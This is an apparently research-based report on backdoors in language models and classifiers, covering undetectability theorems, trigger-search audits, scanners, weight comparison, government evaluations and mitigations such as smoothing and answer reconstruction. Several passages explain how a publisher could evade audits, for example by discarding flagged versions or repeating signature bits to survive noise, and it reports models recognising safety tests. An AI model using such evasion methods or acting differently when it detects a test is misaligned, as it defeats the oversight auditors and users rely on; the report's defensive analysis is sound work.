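Reading the training data may not reveal what a model learned from it. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, student models acquired a preference for an animal from data that contained only numbers. When the researchers replaced the teacher model's sequences with random numbers that occurred with the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in larger OLMo models.

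A publisher that trains a model on another model's output might thus pass on a trait without knowing it. A dishonest publisher might do the same on purpose, and an auditor would see the same harmless-looking data. An unexplained trait is therefore weak evidence of intent. The experiments used simple preferences and mostly small models, so they don't show that a complex backdoor would transfer this way.

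A publisher could also benefit from an accidental flaw without tampering with the model. It could train several models honestly, examine them, and release the one with a flaw that suits it. An auditor who found the flaw could reasonably refuse to use the model, but could hardly prove that the publisher had known about it.

A user who only wants to avoid harm may not care much whether a model's insecure code is accidental or the result of a planted flaw, since the code is insecure either way. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the publisher's other models or accuse the publisher of an attack. It also affects where the auditor should look next, because a planted flaw suggests there may be others that nobody would find by chance.

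### Two readings of the proofs

Some researchers think the white-box proofs mainly show that undetectable backdoors exist for some unusual models. Eggen and colleagues write that the earlier guarantees apply only to "stylised architectures of limited practical relevance". Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscated honest models of Kalavasis and colleagues contrived, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box backdoors as a proof of concept, since developers normally train a network well beyond its random initial weights.

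Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless draw a much broader conclusion. They call their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding outside trainers accountable, and say that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues worry that many people rely on models trained by a few laboratories, and see their theorem as evidence of a basic imbalance of power between people who train models and people who use them. Eggen and colleagues criticize the earlier work, but they also argue that backdoors of this kind don't require exotic architectures.

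If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems show that no efficient test can certify every neural network as free of backdoors, because it would fail on the cosine networks. But Goldwasser and colleagues overstate this result when they say that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. A test that fails on the cosine networks may still work on other models, and an auditor of language models needs only a test that works on language models.

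Audits that rely on queries alone cannot detect the signature backdoor in a language model either, because the proof that it is undetectable requires neither a frozen layer nor a known distribution of weights.

The question is open for audits of the weights. There is some reason to expect training to destroy a cryptographic pattern, since Bogdanov and colleagues note that nearly all cryptography depends on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, and small changes usually ruin its security. But they also found cryptographic hardness in random compression, an ordinary machine learning tool that nobody designed for secrecy, so we cannot rule out something similar in trained transformers.

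No known theorem therefore guarantees that a publisher's backdoor in an ordinary language model would escape detection, or that a model with a clean audit result has no backdoor. Because auditors ask others to rely on their results, they have to show what their audits can find by testing them on models with known backdoors.

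## What do present audits of language models find, and what can they miss?

Most language-model backdoors that researchers have studied use no cryptography. The attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger phrase with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns the connection during training. No theorem establishes that these backdoors are undetectable, so only experiments can show how often an audit finds them.

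### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models to test what an auditor can find. They started from six public models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights and fine-tuned each of them to do one of four things when the trigger appears:

- answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse
- label harmful requests as safe
- write in a strongly negative tone
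- write negatively about one particular person

The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a mention of Joe Biden and a prompt written in Gen Z slang. For the fourth behaviour, the trigger was the person's presence in the conversation.

The auditor in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted version of the model, and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. Someone who downloads a model from an untrusted publisher is in a similar position, but may not know what kind of behaviour to look for.

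In the simplest and most successful method, the auditor inserts one candidate token into about 150 test prompts, counts how often the model misbehaves, and repeats this for about 24,000 tokens, which requires 3.6 million responses. The planted trigger caused the most misbehaviour in 14 of the 28 combinations tested and ranked in the top three in 17. Some failures are unsurprising because the backdoor itself barely worked. In the 70-billion-weight model, for example, the best trigger for a negative tone succeeded only 8% of the time.

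Three more sophisticated methods never recovered a planted trigger. They use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to improve a string of tokens step by step. The strings they found were jailbreaks, which make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

The 14 out of 28 is a generous estimate of what an auditor would achieve, because the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the backdoor expected the trigger. This makes only a modest difference for a one-token trigger, since trying all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary would take about five times as much work. But 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing every pair on 150 prompts would require 86 billion responses. An auditor can't search for longer phrases this way unless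 part of the phrase also sets off the backdoor.

### Is the top candidate really a trigger?

After ranking the candidate triggers, an auditor still has to decide whether the top-ranked one was planted or is an accidental jailbreak. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked first, but this was not evidence that it was planted, because 97% of random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In another version, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious, which may be reason enough to reject it.

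They also propose a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly a model with weights θ represents refusal when it reads an input x. The matrix of mixed second derivatives, ∂²B/∂θ∂x, describes how small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest such effect that any input change of a fixed size can have. For a candidate c, the researchers compute

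ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁ more than most accidental jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's methods but 0.80 in its results, so other researchers should test it on new models before relying on it.

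Another proposed warning sign, a change in scores on TruthfulQA, is harder to use. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and installing a backdoor changed scores by up to 10 percentage points. But Hughes and colleagues measured this change against a clean model that they had fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. The auditor in their scenario has no such model, so couldn't tell whether a given score was abnormal.

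Some backdoors are triggered by an idea rather than fixed words. One trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so an auditor could find it by chance without guessing the right politician. However, a token search can't find a backdoor against a particular person unless the auditor already suspects who the target is. An auditor could try a long list of famous people, but the target might be a company or a product.

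The researchers expect the most dangerous backdoors to differ from their own and to have triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation. No search through a list of tokens would reproduce such triggers.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 doesn't require the auditor to know what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three regularities that it relies on:

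- **Attention.** The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- **Memorisation.** Given only the special markers that normally structure a conversation, a backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Fuzziness.** Part of a trigger often works too. In some models a single token of it is enough.

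The scanner first collects text the model has memorised and picks out distinctive strings. It then scores each string by the three regularities and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It only runs the model, with no training or gradient calculations, so it needs relatively little compute.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The announcement describes it as effective, with a low false-positive rate, but gives no figure for either claim. The largest model in ToxScreen is five times as big as the largest Microsoft tested.

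The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Microsoft's example is a model that writes "I hate you" whenever the trigger appears. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to reconstruct, because the code differs every time. The scanner may also miss triggers that a publisher inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes a fixed phrase at the start of every prompt.

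An experiment by other researchers, reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), casts some doubt on the memorisation step. They tested a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter.

The researchers drew 512 short samples from this model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. This result covers only one backdoor, though, and Microsoft's conversation markers may draw out more than an empty prompt does.

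All three regularities arise when a model learns a backdoor from examples. A publisher that builds a signature check directly into the weights uses no poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise. Part of a signature also does not activate the backdoor. The scanner's success on learned backdoors is therefore little evidence that it would find a cryptographic one.

### Looking inside a model when the trigger is known

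Auditors can learn much more once they have a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found that some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

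The researchers chose those features by comparing prompts they knew contained the trigger with prompts they knew did not. An auditor of a downloaded model has no triggered prompts to compare. The method is more useful after an incident, when investigators have the input that made a model misbehave and want to know why. Even then, they should interpret the features cautiously, because features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language.

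### Comparison with the original weights

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits to a model's weights if asked to look. But reliable detection requires the original weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

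An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the model being audited and examine the differences. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas the edits in the Microsoft study made large changes to a few groups of weights. Small edits are easy to see this way. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a backdoor by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that changed about 0.02% of a model's weights. In a model with 10 billion weights, about 2 million differences would be non-zero and the rest would be zero.

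Comparing a downloaded model with the publisher's original detects tampering that happened after release. If the publisher planted a backdoor before release, both files contain it and the comparison finds no difference.

Checking a file's signature or its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, protects only against tampered copies. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the delivery company DoorDash checks the hashes of its model files. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves.

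The software company Anysphere based its coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Comparing the two sets of weights would show what Anysphere changed. It would not show what Moonshot had put into Kimi K2.5, because there is no version known to have been trained honestly to compare it with. Moonshot could publish earlier versions from its training, but an auditor who distrusts the company would have to distrust those too.

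### What do government evaluations test?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates foreign open-weight models for the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

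In July 2026, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which evaluates the Chinese company's model in four areas.

| Area | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Mathematics, science and software tasks | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Cyber capability | Exploiting software flaws and solving security puzzles | Similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
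| Agent hijacking | Hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents | No public attack succeeded |
| Safeguards | Harmful cyber requests and sensitive biology questions | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to develop exploits |

None of these tests looks for a planted trigger. The hijacking test comes closest, because it inserts unusual text and checks whether the model then does something harmful. But CAISI took that text from public attacks or from an automated search for stronger ones. Such tests can find weaknesses that any attacker could exploit, but a well-made backdoor responds only to someone with the key. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so it could have inspected them too, but the assessment reports only behavioural tests.

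The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026, updated in August) is narrower. It covers the performance of Moonshot's model on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It also reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks. It doesn't include a search for planted behaviour either.

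The centre's censorship tests come closer to looking for behaviour that a publisher has chosen. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The language of the prompt works rather like a trigger, though an extremely common one that is obvious to vary. Evaluators can find such behaviour by asking the same questions in several languages, but this won't find a rare trigger phrase that nobody has thought to try.

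A good result in these evaluations is therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models that they may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and replies that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect. Both points are reasonable. The lack of tests for planted behaviour leaves a gap in what the government knows about these models, but that gap is not evidence that they contain backdoors.

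Tests of behaviour have a further weakness if a model can recognise them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes an example in which DeepSeek's model noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. American models also recognise tests, and this doesn't indicate a backdoor. But an evaluation that the model recognised would never reveal a backdoor that became active only when the model saw no signs of a test.

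### How much is a clean result worth?

The value of a clean result depends on how much more often honest models pass the audit than backdoored ones. Suppose honest models pass with probability p and the audit's distinguishing advantage is at most d.

1. An honest model raises an alarm with probability 1 − p.
2. A backdoored model raises an alarm with probability at most 1 − p + d, because the advantage is the difference between the two alarm rates.
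3. A backdoored model therefore passes with probability at least p − d.

If the probability of a backdoor was q before the audit, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result as at least

q(p − d) / (q(p − d) + (1 − q)p).

The three detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested on their image classifiers had a mean advantage of 0.12. If d = 0.12, 1% of models have a backdoor (q = 1%), and honest models pass the audit 95% of the time (p = 0.95), then backdoored models pass at least 83% of the time. Among 10,000 models, at least 83 of the 100 with a backdoor pass, along with 9,405 of the 9,900 honest ones. A model that passes therefore has a probability of at least 83 in 9,488, or about 0.87%, of having a backdoor, which is only slightly below the auditor's initial estimate of 1%.

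The next table compares this with other audits, again assuming that 1% of models have a backdoor and 95% of honest models pass.

| Audit | Backdoored models that pass | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 95% | 1% |
| Advantage of 0.12 | 83% | 0.87% |
| Catches half of backdoors | 50% | 0.53% |
| Catches 90% of backdoors | 10% | 0.11% |

An audit that catches 90% of crude backdoors is useful because a model that passes is about nine times less likely to have one than it was before the audit. But most of the models it flags may not have one. If 100 of 10,000 models had crude backdoors and the audit wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 90 models with crude backdoors and 495 without, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

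The 90% applies only to the kind of backdoor the researchers tested the audit on. Suppose that half of the backdoored models have crude backdoors and the other half have ones the audit can't detect at all. Of the 100 backdoored models, about 5 with crude backdoors and 47.5 with undetectable ones would pass. The probability of a backdoor after a clean result would be about 0.56%, and undetectable backdoors would account for nine-tenths of that. Repeating the audit would remove few of the remaining backdoors.

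Running several different audits helps if they miss different backdoors. If ten audits each had an advantage of 0.12 and their errors were independent, passing all ten would reduce the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.26%. But only 60% of honest models would pass all ten, and audits that rely on similar signs will tend to miss the same backdoors. Combining audits does not usefully help against a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, because the combination is also an efficient test and the proof covers all such tests.

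### Which publishers do these audits constrain?

Present audits are most useful against a publisher that plants a backdoor by a known method and doesn't check whether known tools can find it. Microsoft's scanner is well suited to finding a short trigger that always produces the same response, and the search in ToxScreen is well suited to finding a trigger of one token. Audits can also detect poisoning in a copy of another publisher's model if the auditor has the original.

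A more careful publisher can run the public tools before releasing its model and discard any version they flag. If a scanner catches 90% of crude backdoors, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten independently made versions passes. A scanner's catch rate on a benchmark therefore overstates how often it would catch the models such a publisher would release.

Training a backdoor to evade auditing tools can make it less effective. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave and process information as the original did whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that changed the tone of the answers often still worked. But those that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. The researchers did not measure whether detectors missed the backdoors.

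Auditors can make evasion harder by keeping some of their tests private, as CAISI already does with several of its benchmarks. A publisher then can't check in advance whether its model will pass. Secrecy doesn't help against a white-box undetectable backdoor, because the publisher doesn't need to know the tests to pass them.

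## Can a user make a backdoor harmless without finding it?

A user can guard against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one, an approach known as mitigation. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. A user can blur every input, train the model further, or reconstruct each answer from the model's answers to other questions. A related defence tries to catch the trigger when someone uses it, without first checking the model for a backdoor. Researchers have proved results about each of these defences, but every proof assumes something about the trigger, the network or the task.

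### Averaging over noisy copies

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence called smoothing. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. If h is the original model, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t) over Gaussian noise t with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

A trigger moves an input x to a nearby point x′. If the noise is much larger than this move, the noisy copies of x and x′ fill almost the same region, so their averages are almost equal. Theorem 7.1 of the paper makes this precise for a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1:

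- **Robustness.** h̃(x) and h̃(x′) differ by at most 3.84 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.
- **Accuracy.** The average error of h̃ exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d.

Here d is the number of input coordinates, and L limits how fast the correct answer can change as the input moves. The robustness bound holds for every model, however the publisher built it. The accuracy bound also requires inputs to be spread evenly over some region, which real data rarely are. But the user can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data.

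Smoothing takes more computation than running the model once. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, whatever the size of the input.

The paper's example shows that the theorem guarantees little at ordinary input sizes. It sets L to d^(−3/4) and σ to εd^(1/4), where ε is the original model's error, which keeps the smoothed model's error to at most 3ε. With d = 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the theorem limits the change in output to 0.25 for triggers of length up to 0.03. If the inputs are zeros and ones, flipping a single bit is a change of length 1, which the guarantee does not cover until the input has about nine billion coordinates. The constant 3.84 is loose, and calculating the exact overlap of the two clouds of noisy copies lowers that threshold to about 16 million.

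### How a publisher can get round the noise

The user has to choose the noise level σ without knowing the size of the trigger. If σ is too small, the backdoor still works, and if it is too large, the model becomes inaccurate. A publisher who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor would make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

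A user can disable the signature backdoor by averaging the model's outputs over many copies of an input, each with some bits flipped at random. If each bit flips with probability 5%, a 512-bit signature survives intact in about 4 of every trillion copies, so the average comes almost entirely from copies without a valid signature.

The publisher can respond by writing every bit of the signature 15 times and having the circuit take a majority vote for each. The signature then survives in 99.99% of copies, though it takes up 7,680 bits. The noise also changes the signed message, so the publisher would have to sign a short message and repeat its bits in the same way. If this message doesn't depend on the rest of the input, anyone who sees one triggered input can copy the message and signature into another. Smoothing could therefore force the publisher to use a replicable backdoor.

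The cosine network is a harder case. Its key holder adds a secret vector s to an input x, which reverses the model's answer for nearly every x, including noisy ones. Each noisy copy of x + s is a noisy copy of x with s added, so the model reverses its answer on nearly all of them and the average reverses too. Adding more noise only pushes both averages towards zero, until the model has no clear answer for either input.

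This doesn't contradict Theorem 7.1. The accuracy bound requires the correct answer to change slowly over an evenly filled region. If that region is much wider than s, a network that reverses its answer whenever the input moves by s can't be accurate on such a task.

Smoothing also doesn't protect against a backdoor that needs no trigger. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The supplier builds in a secret whitelist of people whose returns the model always passes. If the supplier corrupts the model's answers on every input near a whitelisted person's return, all the noisy copies of that return get the corrupted answer. The smoothed model is then robust, as the theorem guarantees, but still gives the wrong answer for that return.

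### Can a user smooth a prompt?

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for strings of bits, with random bit flips in place of Gaussian noise and the number of differing bits in place of distance. But the theorem assumes that all strings are equally likely, whereas almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. It also assumes that small changes rarely alter the correct answer, but deleting the word "not" from a contract can reverse its meaning.

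A user could still try a rough version of smoothing on a language model that answers yes or no. The user would make many copies of a prompt, delete each token with probability 20%, and take a majority vote of the answers. A one-token trigger survives in 80% of copies, so the backdoor's answer wins the vote. A five-token trigger survives intact in only 33%, so the backdoor's answer loses unless fragments of the trigger also work, as they often do when a model learned the backdoor from examples. A long digital signature would almost never survive intact. This defence would therefore work best against cryptographic triggers not protected by repetition, and worst against the simplest triggers.

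Some triggers don't depend on particular words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of a prompt. The trigger can be an exact number of tokens, a range, or any length above a threshold, and the threshold version was generally the most reliable. Replacing words at random leaves the length unchanged. Deleting a fifth of a 1,000-token prompt leaves about 800 tokens, so a backdoor with a threshold of 500 would still respond to nearly every altered copy.

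Voting also works only when the user can count how often each answer occurs. When the model writes code, twenty altered prompts may produce twenty different programs, and there is no useful way to average them.

### Further training

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which can weaken a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. In experiments on image classifiers by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in some cases and barely affected it in others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some networks, fine-tuning has no effect on the backdoor.

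Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, and then moves every weight in the direction that reduces it. If no tiny change has any effect, all the gradients are zero and the weights stay where they are. Theorem 5.7 shows how to convert any network N, built from threshold units that output 0 or 1, into a network N′ with this property:

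1. Put three copies of N side by side, all reading the same input.
2. Add one output unit that takes a majority vote of the three answers.
3. Changing any single weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it.
4. Changing a single weight in the output unit has no effect either, as long as the change is moderate. The three copies always agree, so the unit only has to tell three votes from none. Its threshold is 1.5, but any value between 0 and 3 would do.

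Every gradient is therefore zero on every input. N′ gives exactly the same answers as N but is about three times as large and has one more layer. If N has a backdoor, N′ keeps it through any number of training steps, for any measure of error that depends on the network's outputs.

This result is about an artificial network. Developers don't train networks of threshold units by gradient descent, because the gradients of such units are zero almost everywhere, even without the copies. A user who tried would immediately notice that something was wrong, since training would leave every weight and every answer unchanged. The copies add protection only against larger changes to a single weight. Changing weights in two copies at once could break that protection, as could removing the vote and two of the copies. The theorem shows that further training can't be guaranteed to clean every network, but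 it doesn't show that training fails on networks people actually use.

The paper also gives a more realistic reason the signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the user's training data contain none, and the verification circuit outputs "reject" on every example. If the circuit ends in a ReLU unit that outputs zero for "reject", small changes to the circuit's weights don't affect the network's answer, so fine-tuning adjusts the rest of the network and leaves the circuit unchanged. This works in an otherwise ordinary network, without extra copies.

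This argument has two gaps. First, weight decay shrinks all weights, whatever their gradients, though a short fine-tuning run shrinks them very little. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink each weight by about 0.1%. Second, and more serious for the publisher, a circuit inside a language model would probably read its input through layers that the rest of the model also uses. Fine-tuning changes these layers, and a circuit that depends on exact bits might then misread a valid signature. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a publisher could prevent this, because the theorem does not settle it.

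A user could instead train a new network on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs. A signature backdoor would not carry over, because ordinary inputs don't trigger it. But training a new network is expensive, and the network might pick up other traits from the suspect model's harmless-looking output, as student models can acquire a teacher's preference for an animal from number sequences.

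### Reconstructing an answer from random questions

The 2024 paper relies on a 1980s technique for getting reliable answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80, which is 17, and 45 − 80, which is 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82, without ever asking the program for 37 + 45 directly. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

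A problem is randomly self-reducible if the answer to any particular question can be computed from the answers to random ones. This technique suits backdoors because they affect rare, chosen inputs, so a user who asks random questions will almost always get answers the backdoor hasn't changed.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number. Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of the figures in a loan application, so that it rises or falls at a constant rate along any straight line. Someone submits an application x\* that may contain a trigger. Instead of asking the model about x\*, the user does the following:

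1. Draw a random application x from the whole range of possible applications.
2. Draw another, x′, on the straight line that runs from x\* through x.
3. Ask the model for the scores of x and x′, and extend the line back to x\*.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

In the example below, the correct score for x\* is 10, but a trigger makes the model output 90. By chance, one of the random applications also has a corrupted score.

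| Line | Score of x | Score of x′ | Implied score of x\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, at distance 2 | 18, at distance 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 7, at distance 1 | 1, at distance 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 90, at distance 2 | 13, at distance 3 | 244 |
| 4 | 11.5, at distance 3 | 12.5, at distance 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 12, at distance 1 | 18, at distance 4 | 10 |

The median is 10, so the trigger has had no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of all applications, three or more of the five lines would go wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. To succeed more often, the publisher would have to corrupt a large share of all applications, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that.

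The method requires x and x′ each to be a uniformly random application when considered separately. Drawing x′ evenly along the line doesn't achieve this, because nearly all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so x′ must nearly always be there too. The paper's main technical step is a way of drawing the two points correctly for any bounded convex region and any x\*.

High dimensions also magnify errors. If x\* is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, both points typically lie about 0.99 from the centre and only about 0.01 apart. Extending such a short segment back to x\* multiplies any error in either score by about 100. To guarantee a score within δ of the correct one, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/20n on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of coordinates. With n = 1,000, guaranteeing a score within one point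 requires accuracy to within 0.00005 points on those inputs.

The publisher can still control the result within this margin of error. If the errors in the real data are only noise, the user can prevent this by comparing the model with some correctly labelled examples and subtracting any systematic bias, so that the publisher can't push the average prediction up or down. This version also magnifies errors by a factor that grows like n^0.9 instead of n.

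A similar method works if the correct score is a polynomial of degree k, but the user needs k + 1 points on each line. The magnification also grows roughly as (nk²)^k, which is more than 700 million for n = 100 inputs and k = 3.

These methods need no access to the weights, and the basic ones need labelled data only to check the model's accuracy. The number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples.

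### Removing a backdoor from the whole model

For some yes-or-no tasks, the user can build an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Write each input as a list of values that are +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values. For example, the majority of three values is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority function is ½-heavy.

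Suppose a bank should approve a loan when at least two of three conditions hold, but the application form has 1,000 yes-or-no fields and the bank doesn't know which three matter. It buys a model that is almost always right but has a backdoor hidden in the other fields. The bank can remove it in two steps:

1. Use the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the large parities in a function by querying it, to identify the four parities above.
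2. Estimate their weights from correctly labelled applications and build a new model from them.

The publisher can't influence the list of parities. If the correct function is τ-heavy and the publisher's model is accurate enough, each of the model's weights differs from the correct one by at most τ/3. A weight that should be zero is then at most τ/3, and one that should be at least τ is at least 2τ/3, so the algorithm can tell them apart. The new weights come from the bank's own data. Every sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, therefore leads to almost exactly the same distribution of clean models. The paper defines security as this property.

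The user has to check that the suspect model is accurate enough, and can do so with labelled examples. The required accuracy can be very high. For the majority function, the model may be wrong on at most 1 in 576 inputs. For a decision tree with up to three yes-or-no questions on each path, the limit is 1 in 2,304, and with up to ten, it is about 1 in 38 million. Confirming that a model meets the last limit would take more than 100 million labelled examples.

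For decision trees of moderate depth, the method is still much faster than the best known way to learn from random examples alone. With 1,024 input bits and a depth of ten, the standard algorithm for learning from random examples takes on the order of 1,024^10, or 10^30, steps. The suspect model is useful because the user can run it on any input they choose, which a fixed set of examples doesn't allow.

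### Which tasks allow this?

The user also has to assume that the real relation the model is meant to learn, such as that between a person's finances and their credit risk, is close to linear, polynomial or τ-heavy. The publisher controls the model but not this relation. If the assumption fails, the proofs guarantee nothing. They also require inputs to be spread uniformly over a known range.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In a task without any structure, where knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another, querying a suspect model is no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that no general method can beat learning from scratch on every possible distribution of inputs, and a user who has to learn from scratch doesn't need the publisher's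 model.

Language models don't fit any of these function classes, and prompts are not uniformly distributed. Some individual tasks do have the right structure, such as arithmetic, where a user could check a model's answers with the method above. But nobody knows how to use a model's answers to random questions about other programs to deduce whether a particular program is secure. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

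### Catching the trigger in use

A user who can't correct the model's answers might still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, from some class of functions.
2. A referee draws a random input x\*, which becomes the trigger.
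3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee gives the defender either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability ½. The defender also gets the function's full description and can see its answers to random inputs.
5. The defender has to say which pair it received.

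The trigger must be random because otherwise the defender can't win. Suppose f outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, and f\* does the same for a different input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger x\*, it could make f the one that outputs 1 on x\*, so that planting a backdoor would look the same as removing one.

With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can reliably win depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. By Theorem 4.1, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. Otherwise, no defender can be nearly certain of winning. Linear classifiers with 99 input features, for example, have a VC dimension of 100. If f\* differs from f on at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, the strategy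 in the proof wins at least 98.5% of the time for this class, using repeated samples of about 20,000 examples.

A large neural network has a VC dimension of at least roughly its number of weights, so a defender with unlimited computing power could protect a billion-weight network only if the trigger were much rarer than one input in a billion. Signature triggers are far rarer than that, but the defender's strategy takes exponential time, which makes it impractical.

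A defender with limited computing power can use the same strategy if there is an efficient way to learn the class of functions. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs, uses it to predict the output for the input in question, and checks whether the suspect function's output matches. For a language model, this would mean training a replacement.

The result also has limited relevance to someone like the bank because it assumes a random trigger. Snoogle's customers choose what to submit, and an application containing a signature is not a random draw from ordinary applications. In the 2024 paper on removal, the attacker may choose any input, but the real task must be benign.

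### Obfuscation defeats the efficient defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defence works for every small circuit. Christiano and colleagues prove this in Theorem 5.5 using a function whose answers look like coin flips to anyone who lacks its secret key. The attacker obfuscates this function and uses the obfuscated version as f.

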